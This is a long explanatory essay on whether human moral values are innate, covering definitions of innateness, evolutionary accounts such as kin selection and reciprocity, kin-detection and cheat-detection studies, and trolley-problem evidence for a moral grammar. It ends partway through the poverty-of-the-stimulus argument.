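# Whether Human Moral Values Are Innate, and What Follows for How General Moral Motivation Is

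## What it means for a moral value to be innate

Moral nativism is the view that some specifically moral rules, biases or capacities are innate, which means roughly that people have them without having learned them. Suppose someone offers a woman a million dollars to break a stranger's arm, and she refuses even though nobody would ever find out. Does her refusal come from human nature, or from her parents, her schooling and the law? Could a being with no innate values also have refused? Would every agent that can reason have some motive to refuse, whatever its species and upbringing?

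Where a value came from and how firmly a person holds it are separate questions that need separate evidence. If someone learned to refuse bribes, it doesn't follow that her refusal is a shallow habit that a big enough offer would undo. Learned traits can be as hard to change as innate ones. Nobody is born speaking French, for example, yet a native speaker can't hear a plain French sentence and choose not to understand it.

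Her motive also matters. She may be acting from moral motivation, moved by her judgement that breaking the man's arm is wrong. Or she may just hate the thought of his pain. That would be a prosocial motive, a desire to help, share or spare others, which need not involve any moral judgement. The philosopher Jesse Prinz points out in *Is Morality Innate?* that bees die defending their colonies and that we don't credit them with a moral sense. Innate kindness would be some evidence for innate morality, but the two are different.

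### Three accounts of "innate"

A trait's presence at birth is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to be innate, although "present at birth" is the plainest reading of the word. Beards grow more than a decade after birth, and most people would still call them innate. Newborns have also already spent nine months in an environment that can change them. A child whose mother took thalidomide during pregnancy, for example, may be born without the usual ten fingers. So newborns' lack of moral judgements is no evidence against moral nativism, and a preference that appeared on the first day of life would not by itself establish it.

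*Innateness and Canalization*, by the philosopher André Ariew (1996), gives a more careful account. It starts from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's observation that female mallards raised entirely among pintail ducks show no sexual interest in pintail drakes, but begin their own species' courtship behaviour the first time they see a male mallard. Their development reaches the same result despite a very odd upbringing. The biologist C. H. Waddington called this canalisation, and pictured it as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys, where the deeper the valley, the more shaking it takes to knock the ball into another one. Ariew proposes that a trait is innate to the degree that its development is canalised, meaning that it will reach the same end state whatever the starting conditions and whatever happens on the way. Limbs are highly canalised, while speaking French is not, because it depends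 on very specific experience. In the bribe example, the woman's aversion to hurting people would be innate to the extent that children would develop it whether their parents were kind or cruel, and whether they grew up in peace or in war.

But some things that people learn or acquire from their environment are just as dependable. Mallon and Weinberg (2006), in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, give two examples from the earlier literature. Practically everyone comes to believe that water is wet, and humans typically pick up a certain gut bacterium from food and drink. Both occur across the normal range of environments, yet neither seems innate. Widening the range to include unusual environments doesn't solve the problem. A child raised entirely on orange juice might never form the belief about water, but one such case among so many ordinary ones would make the belief only slightly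 less innate. Unusual environments would also include exposure to thalidomide in the womb, which would make having ten fingers less innate too. Ariew recognised the problem and later distinguished traits that develop regardless of the environment from traits that depend on some feature of it that happens never to vary. Mallon and Weinberg accept this distinction but deny that canalisation, as he defines it, separates the two.

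Like the belief about water, a moral value could be universal without being innate. Almost anywhere, a child who hits other children will find that they cry, hit back and stop playing with her. A rule against hitting playmates could therefore appear in every society even if each child had learned it from experience.

The philosopher Richard Samuels looks instead at how a trait came about. On his account, which Mallon and Weinberg set out in detail, a mental structure is innate if even a complete psychology could not explain how the person acquired it, and if it would arise in the course of normal development. The first condition rules out structures acquired through perception, conditioning or inference, and leaves the explanation to biology. The second is needed to rule out cases like an imaginary pill that rearranges the brain so that whoever swallows it knows Latin. No psychological process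 produced that knowledge, but nobody would call it innate. The second condition also rules out real cases, since brain damage can make a person psychopathic without teaching him anything.

Both conditions are vague, because the border between psychology and neuroscience is blurry and keeps moving, and "normal" is hard to define. Depression, for example, is fairly common among teenagers and may have a purely chemical explanation, but few people would call it innate. Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, thinks the old definition, "not learned", works better than Samuels's replacement. He proposes that any learning process must take in input caused by the environment and must follow some rule for generalising from that input. His best example is the wiring between eye and brain in mammals. Early in development, spontaneous bursts of activity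 in the retina tune the connections, and the tuning even conforms to a known learning rule. But it fails the first test for learning because the bursts come from inside the animal.

Ritchie's test and Samuels's normality condition together give a usable definition, on which a value is innate if it develops without learning across the normal range of human environments. ("Hardwired" is the popular word for the strong form of this.) "Normal" is still vague, so anyone using the definition should say which environments they mean. Finding a value everywhere is not enough to show that it is innate in this sense. Someone also has to show that it wasn't learned, which is much harder.

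### Griffiths's objection

Some philosophers would stop using the word "innate" altogether. Griffiths (2001), in *What is Innateness?*, argues that the concept is irretrievably confused. In his view, it belongs to folk essentialism, the pre-scientific belief that every species has an inner nature that explains how its members look and behave, and better definitions are unlikely to change that belief. He would rather have new, neutral terms for the several notions the word covers.

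The biologist Patrick Bateson found at least six meanings of "innate" in use: present at birth, due to a genetic difference, adapted over evolution, unchanging through development, shared by the whole species, and not learned. *Innateness and the sciences* (Mameli and Bateson, 2006) later examined twenty-six candidate definitions, of which eight survived scrutiny, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009). Whether even those eight properties tend to occur together is an open empirical question. A researcher who finds evidence for one property may therefore assume another without justification, for example by concluding that a value is unchangeable because it is present at birth, or genetic because it is found in every culture.

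Experimental evidence suggests that people do think this way. Griffiths and colleagues gave volunteers descriptions of birdsong that varied in whether the song was insensitive to the environment, whether the whole species shared it, and whether it had a function. Each feature made people more willing to call the song innate, though function had the smallest effect. Insensitivity to the environment was enough on its own. Joshua Knobe and Samuels put the same questions to scientists, who answered like everyone else, though the sample was small and the questions covered only birdsong. They also found that people were less willing to call a behaviour innate if it was morally bad. This is a reason to be wary of intuition in this debate, since kindness will tend to seem more innate than cruelty before anyone has gathered evidence.

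Ritchie replies that different fields may use a word differently without anybody confusing the meanings. That is true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports cases in which researchers in psychology and biology did slide from one meaning to another. Griffiths's objection seems strong against the bare claim that "morality is innate" and fairly weak against a claim that specifies which property it is about, such as that children in every kind of household come to dislike cruelty without being taught, which is clear even if it is false.

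### Universal, heritable, adaptive

Universality is one of the three properties most often mistaken for innateness. Every human society cooks, for example, but people have to learn how. Prinz lists other things found in most cultures (fire, weapons, clothing, marriage). He sensibly explains that people everywhere face many of the same problems with the same mental abilities, so they often find the same solutions.

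Heritability is the most technical of the three and probably the most misleading. It is the fraction H² = Vg/Vp, where Vp is how much people in a population vary in a trait and Vg is the part of that variation associated with genetic differences. Having five fingers on each hand is about as innate as a trait can be, but if everyone has five, Vp is zero and heritability is undefined. If a few people have fewer, and only because of accidents or exposure to a drug in the womb, then Vg is zero and so is heritability.

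A trait can also be perfectly heritable and still respond a great deal to upbringing. Ariew describes a hypothetical adoption study in which children's IQ scores correlate perfectly with those of their biological parents and not at all with those of their adoptive parents. Heritability is then 1, the maximum. But the children's average equals that of the adoptive parents, twenty points above that of the biological parents, so the new homes appear to have raised every child's score. Twin studies estimate heritability, so they can't settle whether a value is innate. They measure what makes people differ, whereas moral nativism is mostly a claim about what people have in common.

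Innate traits need not be adaptations. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection favoured for its effect, while a by-product came along with something else that selection favoured. The redness of blood is innate, since nobody learns it, but it is a by-product of the chemistry of the molecule that carries oxygen, and the colour itself did not help our ancestors. An adaptation can also depend on learning. A song sparrow's song helps it to breed, but what it sings depends heavily on what it hears other males sing.

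### What might be innate

Once "innate" is defined more clearly, the disagreement about morality becomes one of degree. The candidates below are ordered by how much of a person's moral code biology might determine, from most to least.

1. Moral rules. People come with definite prohibitions, such as one against harming the innocent. Prinz compares the most rigid innate traits to insect behaviour, which runs off like a fixed program. A looser version has a few settings: in a fish called the blue-headed wrasse, the largest female turns male when the male leader dies, and moral rules might likewise have a small number of variants among which a culture selects.
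2. Biases toward some rules. Nothing dictates the rule, but children pick up certain rules more readily than others, so that "don't hurt your brother" sticks after fewer repetitions than "don't eat with your left hand".
3. Social drives. People innately enjoy company, grow attached to others and dislike seeing them suffer. The rules come later, when people who care about one another have to live together.
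4. A capacity for norms. People have an evolved ability to pick up whatever rules their group has and to enforce them, much as a starling has an evolved ability to copy songs and no particular song built in.
5. General learning only. People learn morality with the same abilities that they use for learning to drive.

The order reflects how much of the finished code is fixed in advance, which doesn't quite match who counts as a moral nativist. Someone who believes in a dedicated capacity for norms is a nativist, even though that capacity would absorb almost any code. Believing only in innate social drives isn't enough, because nothing specifically moral is innate on that view. Prinz, for example, thinks that people are naturally gregarious and may be biologically prone to care about each other, but concludes that morality is a by-product of faculties that evolved for other purposes. Usage varies,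 though. Nielsen (2013), in *It's Complicated*, applies "nativism" to any theory that endows the mind with innate ideas, principles or mechanisms, which covers nearly everyone.

Nobody holds a position that assumes less innateness than the last one listed, because a mind with nothing innate couldn't learn. Even behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by conditioning, relied on innate "factory settings", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*. So people who describe opponents of moral nativism as believers in a blank slate attribute to them a view that hardly anyone could hold.

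### Three meanings of "reward"

A popular argument for nativism is that people without innate values would do anything for reward. Assessing this argument requires clarifying the word "reward" as well as "innate". The million dollars is an offered reward, something that another party gives for an act. A reward signal is an event inside a brain or other learning system that strengthens the behaviour preceding it. The reward function is the rule that determines which events produce that signal. If a toddler is given a biscuit for sharing her toys, the biscuit is the offered reward. The reward signal is whatever happens in her brain that makes her more likely to share next time. Her reward function determines that sweet food produces this signal, and perhaps that another child's smile does too.

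Money has no obvious place in a newborn's reward function and comes to matter once a child learns what it buys. The woman who turns down the million may have a reward system that works perfectly, because imagining the stranger's scream could be worse for her than losing the money. A signal that shaped a person's habit also need not be what the person now wants. For example, someone who learned honesty through her parents' praise can stay honest where no one will ever praise her.

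Everyone in the dispute has to assume some innate reward function, since learning from reward can't begin until something is rewarding. They disagree about what it covers. If it includes other people's pain and pleasure from the start, social drives are innate. If it covers only things like food, warmth and one's own bodily pain, concern for strangers has to be learned.

### Three meanings of "general"

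People who ask how general moral motives are may mean at least three things. They may be asking whether a motive holds across offers and situations, such as whether the woman would still refuse if she were offered ten million, if she were tired, or if her boss told her to do it. They may be asking whether it extends equally to everyone she cares about, so that it makes no difference to her whether the arm belongs to a neighbour or to a foreigner she will never meet. The most ambitious question is whether the motive is shared by all reasoning agents, so that any being able to reason would have some motive to refuse.

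A motive can have one of these properties without the others. A man who would not hurt his kin for any sum, but would hurt an outsider for fifty dollars, has a strong motive that covers very few people. Another man may feel some concern for every human being alive, but so weakly that he would betray any of them for ten thousand dollars. Neither example settles whether a reasoning agent could exist that feels no such concern at all.

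Experiments and field studies with humans can show how firmly people refuse and whom they are willing to spare, but they can't show what every possible reasoner would want. Even a motive that all humans shared from birth might be peculiar to our species. Anyone who holds that reason itself supplies the motive therefore needs an argument about reason, because facts about human infancy can't establish that claim.

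## How natural selection could produce moral motives

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a moral sense once its intellect was about as developed as a human's. Social instincts lead an animal to enjoy company, feel some sympathy for its companions and help them. Hunger or fear can easily overpower these instincts briefly, but hunger passes once the animal has eaten, whereas the social instincts hardly ever go away. An animal that can remember what it did will therefore notice afterwards that the urge it gave in to has gone and the one it ignored is still there. Darwin thought remorse began in this way. His example was the swallow, which sometimes migrates while its last chicks are still in the nest. He wrote that the mother would be in agony if, after arriving, she could picture her chicks dying. Language later allows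 a group to make its wishes known to each member, and habit makes those wishes easier to obey.

On this account, conscience arises wherever sympathy and a good memory occur together, so selection never had to favour it directly. Its content could differ between species, and Darwin thought that hive-bees with human intellects would have a very different moral code. But it is hard to see how selection could favour sympathy. Helping others puts the helper at a disadvantage, so helpers should leave fewer offspring than animals that accept help and give none, and the instinct to help should die out.

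### Relatives and partners

The biologist William Hamilton solved part of the puzzle in 1964. Relatives carry copies of the same genes, so a gene that makes its carrier help relatives can spread even if the carrier loses by it. According to Hamilton's rule, it will spread when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring. The r stands for relatedness, which is roughly the chance that the two share a given gene because they inherited it from the same ancestor. It is 0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings and 0.125 for first cousins.

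Suppose that a woman who jumps into a river to save someone has, on average, one fewer child as a result, and the person she saves has three more. If he is her full brother, rb is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so a gene that inclines her to jump will spread. If he is her half-brother, rb is only 0.75 and the gene will not spread. A cousin would have to gain more than eight children for the gene to spread. Hamilton's rule only describes which genes spread, and nobody has to calculate r. Selection would favour affection, such as the woman's strong wish that her brother should live.

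In *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, Robert Trivers (1971) explained how helping could evolve between people who aren't related. In his example, a drowning man has a one in two chance of dying if nobody jumps in, and a one in twenty chance of drowning along with his rescuer if somebody does. If he later saves his rescuer at the same odds, each has swapped a one in two chance of dying for about one in ten, with one in twenty from each rescue.

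The man would do even better, though, if he accepted the rescue and never jumped in himself. Reciprocity can only last if cheats lose future help. Robert Axelrod and Hamilton modeled this in 1981 with two people who meet repeatedly, with a probability w of meeting again each time. Suppose one of them helps for as long as the other does. If the other cheats from the first meeting, he gains b and then nothing. If he keeps cooperating, he gains (b − c)/(1 − w) in total, which is more than b whenever wb > c. For example, if helping takes 1 from the helper and gives 5 to the recipient, cooperating is better as long as the chance of another meeting is above one in five. Trivers thought selection had produced several emotions to manage such exchanges: liking for people who help, gratitude, anger at cheats, and guilt that drives a cheat to make amends.

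Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber (2013) argue in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* that the sense of fairness evolved because people can change partners. A hunter who demands four fifths of a joint catch will lose his companions to someone who takes half, while one who always settles for a fifth will attract companions but get too little food. Where partners contribute equally and can easily leave, competition pushes them toward equal shares. Selection would then favour a motive to treat partners fairly, which neither affection nor gratitude guarantees.

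When a good reputation attracts partners, selection may favour people who are fair over people who only pretend to be, partly because pretending requires good judgement every time. If a friendship is worth 100 units to a man over his lifetime and he could gain 5 by secretly betraying it, a perfectly calculating man would betray it whenever the chance of discovery was below 5%. But he would have to estimate that chance correctly, and if he were discovered even once, he would lose twenty times what he stood to gain. His friends also have reason to avoid calculating people, who will leave them when they are badly hurt and unlikely ever to repay any help.

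In the National Humanities Center's *Moral Camouflage or Moral Monkeys?*, the philosopher Peter Railton argues that selection for better pretenders would also have favoured people better at spotting them. He thinks loyalty and empathy are credible signs of a good partner because nobody can switch them on or off at will. He also cites a long-term study by the anthropologist Joan Silk and colleagues, who found that strong, lasting bonds between female baboons, even unrelated ones, could do more for their longevity than gaining rank. This is evidence that bonds are beneficial, but not that sincere partners do better than good pretenders. Railton expects some opportunism to survive, particularly where people move often and can escape their reputations, and he expects sincere concern to favour "our kind".

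If this argument is right, it helps explain why the woman in the bribe example refused. Her refusal looks less wasteful if people evolved to care about others without checking each time whether they gain by it than if they evolved to calculate their own advantage.

### Kin detection

Selection can only favour helping relatives if people can tell who their relatives are. The same ability would help them avoid having children with close kin, since such children are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. Psychologists have probably specified this mechanism in more detail than any other that might underlie a moral rule.

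In 1891 Edward Westermarck, a Finnish social scientist, proposed that children who grow up together lose sexual interest in each other. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf later found support for this in Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl as a future wife for their son. These couples had fewer children and divorced more often than other couples, except where the husband was at least nine years older than the wife.

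Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, tested whether growing up with a sibling also affects moral judgement. They asked 186 students in California to rank nineteen acts by how wrong they were, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister whom the students didn't know. Among the 112 students with a sibling of the opposite sex, those who had lived with one for longer tended to judge sibling incest more harshly (the correlation was 0.29). Genetic relatedness made no difference once the researchers controlled for years of living together. The correlation was 0.61 among students whose only opposite-sex siblings were step-siblings or adoptive siblings, but there were only thirteen of them.

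How harshly the students judged sibling incest had almost no correlation (0.01) with the years they had lived with a sibling of the same sex. This is evidence against the explanation that children in stable, traditional families both live with their siblings for longer and grow up stricter about sex, because that should have produced a similar effect for siblings of either sex. The effect of living with a sibling of the opposite sex also remained after controlling for the parents' attitudes to sex, but it was modest, accounting for about 11% of the variation in the students' judgments.

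A later paper, *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007), added a second cue. An older child usually sees her mother caring for a newborn, which is excellent evidence that the baby is her sibling. A younger child can't have seen this happen with an older sibling, so he has to rely on how long they live together. The researchers therefore predicted that years of living together would affect helpfulness only in people who hadn't seen their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn. They measured helpfulness by asking 154 students how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling.

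| Measure | Correlation with years together, without the mother cue | Correlation with years together, with the mother cue | p-value for the difference in pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours and willingness to donate a kidney | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling (ranking) | 0.33 | −0.10 | 0.003 |
| Disgust at sexual contact with the sibling (rating, men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 | 0.02 |
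| Condemning incest between other people | 0.38 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

The prediction was unusual and specific, and the results for helping and disgust fit it well. The evidence on condemnation is weaker because the interaction was not significant and only 74 people contributed to it. They came from a sample of 186 with the same numbers of men and women and the same average age as the 2003 sample, so this is probably a new analysis of the old data rather than a replication.

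Lieberman and colleagues also argue that the cues must be innate. To learn that living together indicates kinship, a child would have to check it against who her relatives are, which is what she is trying to find out. Her parents may not be a reliable source, because, as Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016) point out in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, parents have different genetic interests from their children. A mother is equally related to all her children, so she gains if a boy values his half-sister's welfare as much as his own, whereas Hamilton's rule implies that he should give it a quarter of the weight. Even if the argument works, only the rule that turns cues into feelings would be innate, not an aversion to a particular brother.

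Sznycer and colleagues later ran six studies in California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina, and again found that both cues predicted how much people helped their siblings. Seeing a father care for a newborn had no effect.

The results for incest are more mixed. Lespiau and Kaminski (2016), in *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, gave 140 women in France stories about incest and found that years spent living with a sister significantly predicted their disgust, but years with a brother did not. The effect of living with a sister is a problem for the 2003 study, which relied on finding no such effect to rule out family background as the explanation.

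Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, surveyed 1,863 adults about their behaviour, and 13% reported some sexual contact with a sibling. People who had seen their mother with the newborn were no more or less likely to report it. Those who grew up in close proximity to their sibling were slightly less likely to, but this association disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. This is weaker evidence against Westermarck's hypothesis than it seems, because those factors included disgust and sexual interest, through which proximity would have its effect. Much of the contact was also childhood play, beginning at about age ten on average, while the hypothesis is mainly about adults.

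### From aversion to condemnation

Even if Westermarck was right that people develop an aversion to sex with those they grew up with, it isn't obvious why they would object to what strangers do. Cofnas (2020), in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?*, develops two objections to explaining the incest taboo by this aversion. The philosopher Bernard Williams noticed that the aversion is to childhood companions, while the taboo covers siblings, including any who grew up apart. Wolf noticed that the taboo applies to everybody, although the aversion concerns only one's own behaviour. Many people have a strong aversion to eating liver, for example, without wanting to forbid it.

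Lieberman and colleagues suggest two possible links. Empathy might make people feel disgust on behalf of others, which they then experience as disapproval. Or selection might have favoured interfering in other people's incest, because in a small band those people would often have been one's own relatives. Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila develop the second idea in *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement* (2012). They argue that an inbred child reduces the fitness of the couple's whole family, and predict that people will oppose incest in proportion to how much it reduces their own fitness.

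If condemnation worked that way, people should judge incest between their own siblings more harshly than incest between strangers. Lespiau and Kaminski divided 140 women among nine versions of a story about incest. The women's negative emotions were stronger when the story was about themselves or their siblings, but their moral judgements did not change significantly. With so few women per version, the study could have missed a small effect. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* found in a large population sample that people's choices about which incest to avoid closely followed its genetic costs, but it leaves open whether cultural norms produce the pattern.

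The empathy explanation requires disgust to make people judge an innocent act wrong, and Cofnas finds little evidence that it does. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at a particular word and then had them read about a student choosing discussion topics. When the word appeared, their average rating of how wrong the student's behaviour was rose from 2.7 to 14 on a 100-point scale, which is still close to "not at all wrong". Many things, such as picking one's nose in private, strike people as disgusting but not immoral. Royzman (2011) reports earlier research in which beliefs about harm were a better predictor than negative feelings of whether people moralised sibling incest.

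Israel's kibbutzim allow a more direct test, because they raised unrelated children together in groups of about fifteen. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel (2012) reported that former members of these groups who had lived together for longer felt more aversion to sex with each other and disapproved of it more in other people. Cofnas re-examined their data and found that time spent together had no significant effect on moral judgement in the first of their two surveys. In the second it did (a correlation of 0.34 in the predicted direction), but when people ranked ten acts from most to least wrong, they gave sex between kibbutz classmates an average rank of 8.86, making it less wrong than speeding on the motorway. Sex between siblings averaged 3.76. Other researchers interviewed former kibbutz children and found that about half recalled moderate or strong attraction to at least one member of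 their group, which also casts doubt on the aversion.

Cofnas concludes that Westermarck's theory can't explain the taboo, and thinks it more likely that people noticed that inbreeding produced unhealthy children. He makes a strong case about where the rule came from, but it doesn't explain away the correlation of 0.29. The two are compatible if people learn the rule from others and having lived with a sibling makes some of them feel it more strongly. Biology would then affect how strongly people hold a moral rule without being the source of the rule.

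The same gap exists between affection for kin and family duties. Selection may well have made a father want to help his children, but the moral rule is that *every* parent should help their own children, and his neighbour's obeying it does not help spread his genes. Cofnas notes that many societies also have rules against nepotism, which forbid some of the help that kin selection would favour.

### Detecting cheats

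If reciprocity shaped human psychology, people should be good at noticing when someone accepts the benefits of a deal without keeping their side of it. Cosmides and Tooby, in *Evolutionary Psychology, Moral Heuristics, and the Law*, propose that natural selection gave the mind many separate moral heuristics, each suited to a different kind of social situation our ancestors faced. The main evidence for a heuristic for detecting cheating comes from a puzzle the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s.

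Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show D, F, 3 and 7. Which would you have to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other"? The answer is D and 7, because only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3. But if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the underage person.

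People might do better with a drinking rule simply because they know about drinking laws. To rule this out, Leda Cosmides (1989), in *The Logic of Social Exchange*, used unfamiliar rules, such as "if a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face". Some people read a story in which married men had tattoos and only they were allowed to eat cassava, a prized food. Others read a story in which the rule only described who ate what. Most of the first group found the right cards and few of the second did, so familiarity alone is not a good explanation. When she reversed the rule to "if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root", people still tended to pick the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. Those choices catch cheats but are logically wrong, which suggests that people were not just reasoning better.

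Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak (1985) had already offered a rival explanation, that people learn a general way of reasoning about permissions of every kind. In *Relevance Theory Explains the Selection Task*, Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto (1995) argued that people turn over whichever cards the wording makes seem relevant, and that a story about cheating makes the cheat relevant. They greatly improved performance on rules unrelated to exchange by wording the problem so that readers would think of the cases that would break the rule. The tasks also differ, since people have to judge whether a rule is true in the original puzzle and who is disobeying it in the cassava puzzle.

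Cosmides and her colleagues replied with further experiments in which people did worse if the rule-breaker had nothing to gain or had only made a mistake. A general skill at reasoning about permissions doesn't predict this, though relevance might, because an honest mistake is less interesting than a fraud. So the task shows that adults readily look for cheats, but it is poor evidence for a dedicated mechanism. It is even poorer evidence that such a mechanism is innate, because adults have had years to learn from being cheated. Looking for cheats isn't a moral judgement either, since people such as bank robbers dividing their takings may do it only to protect their own share.

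### Is moral judgement an adaptation?

Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), argues that selection favoured moral judgement itself. Cooperation often benefits people in the long run, but they are short-sighted and can talk themselves out of a prudent plan. They find it harder to excuse an act that they think is forbidden regardless of what they want. Ancestors who thought this way would have given in to temptation less often and made more reliable partners. Joyce doesn't think sympathy could have had the same effect. A man who harms someone he loves will be miserable, but unless he can think that he did *wrong*, he will not think that he deserves punishment.

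Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon, in *Evolution of Morality* (2010), accept that many components of moral psychology evolved, including some emotions, and find it plausible that selection favoured a general capacity to learn and enforce norms. They doubt that it favoured moral judgement as a special kind of norm judgement. Every known society has norms, but they see little evidence that every society separates moral norms from rules about food, dress or ritual as modern Westerners do. They are also unconvinced that the benefits Joyce describes require anything specifically moral, since a strong dislike of cheating or a deeply internalised norm about sharing might keep a person honest just as well.

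Alternatively, moral judgement may be a by-product of other evolved abilities. Darwin's account suggests this, because in it selection favours sympathy and intelligence for their own advantages, and conscience comes from having both. The biologist Francisco Ayala has defended a similar view, that people make moral judgements because they are intelligent enough to foresee consequences, compare them and choose. Reading is also a by-product of evolved abilities. Nearly everyone who has lessons can learn to read, and reading relies on eyesight and language, which selection produced, but writing is too recent for selection to have adapted the brain to it.

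Joyce's hypothesis could still be true, but showing that moral judgement would have been useful doesn't show that selection produced it for that use. So far nobody has found a feature of moral judgement that sympathy, norm learning and general intelligence couldn't together explain. The evolutionary case for prosocial motives is much stronger. The models show how they could spread, other social animals have similar ones, and researchers in several countries have found that people help siblings according to the predicted cues. Selection may well have given the woman in the bribe example her horror of the man's pain, and perhaps her readiness to absorb her community's rules about violence. It is still an open question whether selection also gave her the thought that breaking his arm would be wrong.

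## Whether moral rules are innate in the way grammar may be

Some moral nativists look for evidence in the moral judgements people make now, rather than in how selection might have produced them. Sripada (2008), in *Nativism and moral psychology*, sets out three models of how innate structure could shape the content of a moral code. People might have innate rules, innate principles with parameters, or only innate biases toward some rules. Parameters are blanks in a principle that each culture fills in. For example, everyone might have the principle "don't kill members of group X" and learn from their society who belongs to X.

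The models differ in how much variation they allow. If whole rules were innate, every society should have the same ones. If parameters were innate, moral codes should differ in only a limited number of ways. Innate biases would make some rules common but none universal. Societies disagree about when killing is allowed, and some have even required it, which counts against the idea that whole rules are innate. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) gives the example of a man who catches his wife with a lover. Some societies have expected him to kill her, while others have expected her relatives to kill her. Hauser, Young and Cushman therefore prefer principles with parameters, an idea from linguistics.

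### The comparison with grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children couldn't learn a language from the patchy evidence they hear unless they already had some unconscious knowledge of what grammars are like. For example, English speakers can shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but they don't shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Hardly anyone can say what the rule is, and parents don't teach it, yet according to Hauser and colleagues young children never break it.

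In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls suggested that people's sense of justice might also depend on principles they can't state. Susan Dwyer, John Mikhail and Marc Hauser later turned this suggestion into a research programme. They claim that everyone has the same innate, unconscious principles for judging acts, and that children use them to build the moral code of their culture. *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007) named the programme after Chomsky's universal grammar. *The Mentalist Theory of Ethics and Law* (Mahlmann, 2023) takes a similar approach to law.

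People can judge acts they have never heard of, so they can't just be remembering a verdict on each one. Hauser and colleagues propose that the mind first analyses an event into parts: who did what to whom, what they believed and intended, and what happened as a result. It then applies a principle to those parts, such as that intentionally causing harm is impermissible. As in a sentence, it matters which part plays which role. Most people would condemn a mother who hit her three-year-old son for no reason, but few would condemn the son for hitting her.

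In the strong version of this proposal, the analysis produces the verdict by itself, and any emotion comes afterwards. In the weak version, the analysis comes first, but emotion or conscious reasoning may then produce the verdict. The weak version is hard to deny, since nobody can resent a shove for being deliberate without first noticing that it was deliberate. But it is compatible with people learning all their moral principles.

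### The trolley evidence

The best-known evidence for unconscious moral principles comes from trolley problems, which are imaginary cases invented by philosophers. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a passenger called Denise can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In another, Frank is on a footbridge and can save the five only by pushing a large man into the trolley's path. In 2003 and 2004, Hauser and colleagues put these cases and two others to about 5,000 people on a website, and counted only each person's answer to the first case they read. They found that 89% thought it was permissible for Denise to turn the trolley, but only 11% thought it was permissible for Frank to push the man.

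Both choices kill one person and save five, so people can't have been simply counting lives or applying an absolute ban on killing. They may have been following the doctrine of double effect, which says it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. Denise's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty, whereas Frank's depends on the man's body stopping the trolley. But Frank also has to use physical force on his victim and endanger someone who was safe, and either could explain why people object.

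The other two cases remove those differences. Ned and Oscar can each flip a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track. The side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still hit the five people unless something on the loop stopped it. On Ned's loop, the only thing heavy enough to do that is a man. Oscar's loop has a heavy object that would stop the trolley, but a man is standing in front of it. Ned would therefore be using the man's death as a means of saving the five, while in Oscar's case the death would be a side effect. Of the people asked, 55% thought it was permissible for Ned to flip the switch, and 72% thought it was permissible for Oscar.

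So the distinction between means and side effects seems to influence people, but the gap fell from 78 percentage points to 17 once the other differences were gone. Most people were also willing to let Ned use the man as a means. If a principle against this were part of a universal moral grammar, we might expect people to agree about Ned roughly as much as English speakers agree that "Him loves her" is ungrammatical.

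Most people couldn't explain their judgements. The researchers asked people who had judged a pair of cases differently to say why, and accepted any answer that named a real difference between the cases and based the judgement on it. Even so, only 30% managed this for Denise and Frank, and 13% for Ned and Oscar. Many of the others called it a gut feeling or said they couldn't explain it. This is good evidence that people don't reach these judgements by consciously applying a principle. It isn't evidence that the principle is innate, because people who have learned to ride a bicycle usually can't explain how they balance either.

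The contrast between Denise and Frank appeared in every national, religious, educational and age group that was large enough to test, except among sixteen people from Ireland, where it fell just short of statistical significance. But most of the volunteers came from English-speaking countries and all of them had internet access, so they had a good deal of culture in common. (US investigators later found that Hauser had fabricated and falsified data, but in experiments with monkeys, which damages his claims about animal minds rather than these surveys.)

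### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Moral nativists need a further argument to get from unconscious principles to innate ones. Chomsky had argued that children know more about grammar than their experience could have taught them, so part of that knowledge must be innate. Mikhail makes the same argument about morality in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* and elsewhere. It has four premises:

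1. Children judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions, and intended harm more harshly than harm that somebody merely foresaw.
2. To do this, they must have rules about abstract properties, such as whether a harm was a means or a side effect.
3. Nobody teaches them these rules, and they couldn't work them out from what they see and hear.
4. Knowledge that people have, and couldn't have got from experience, is innate.

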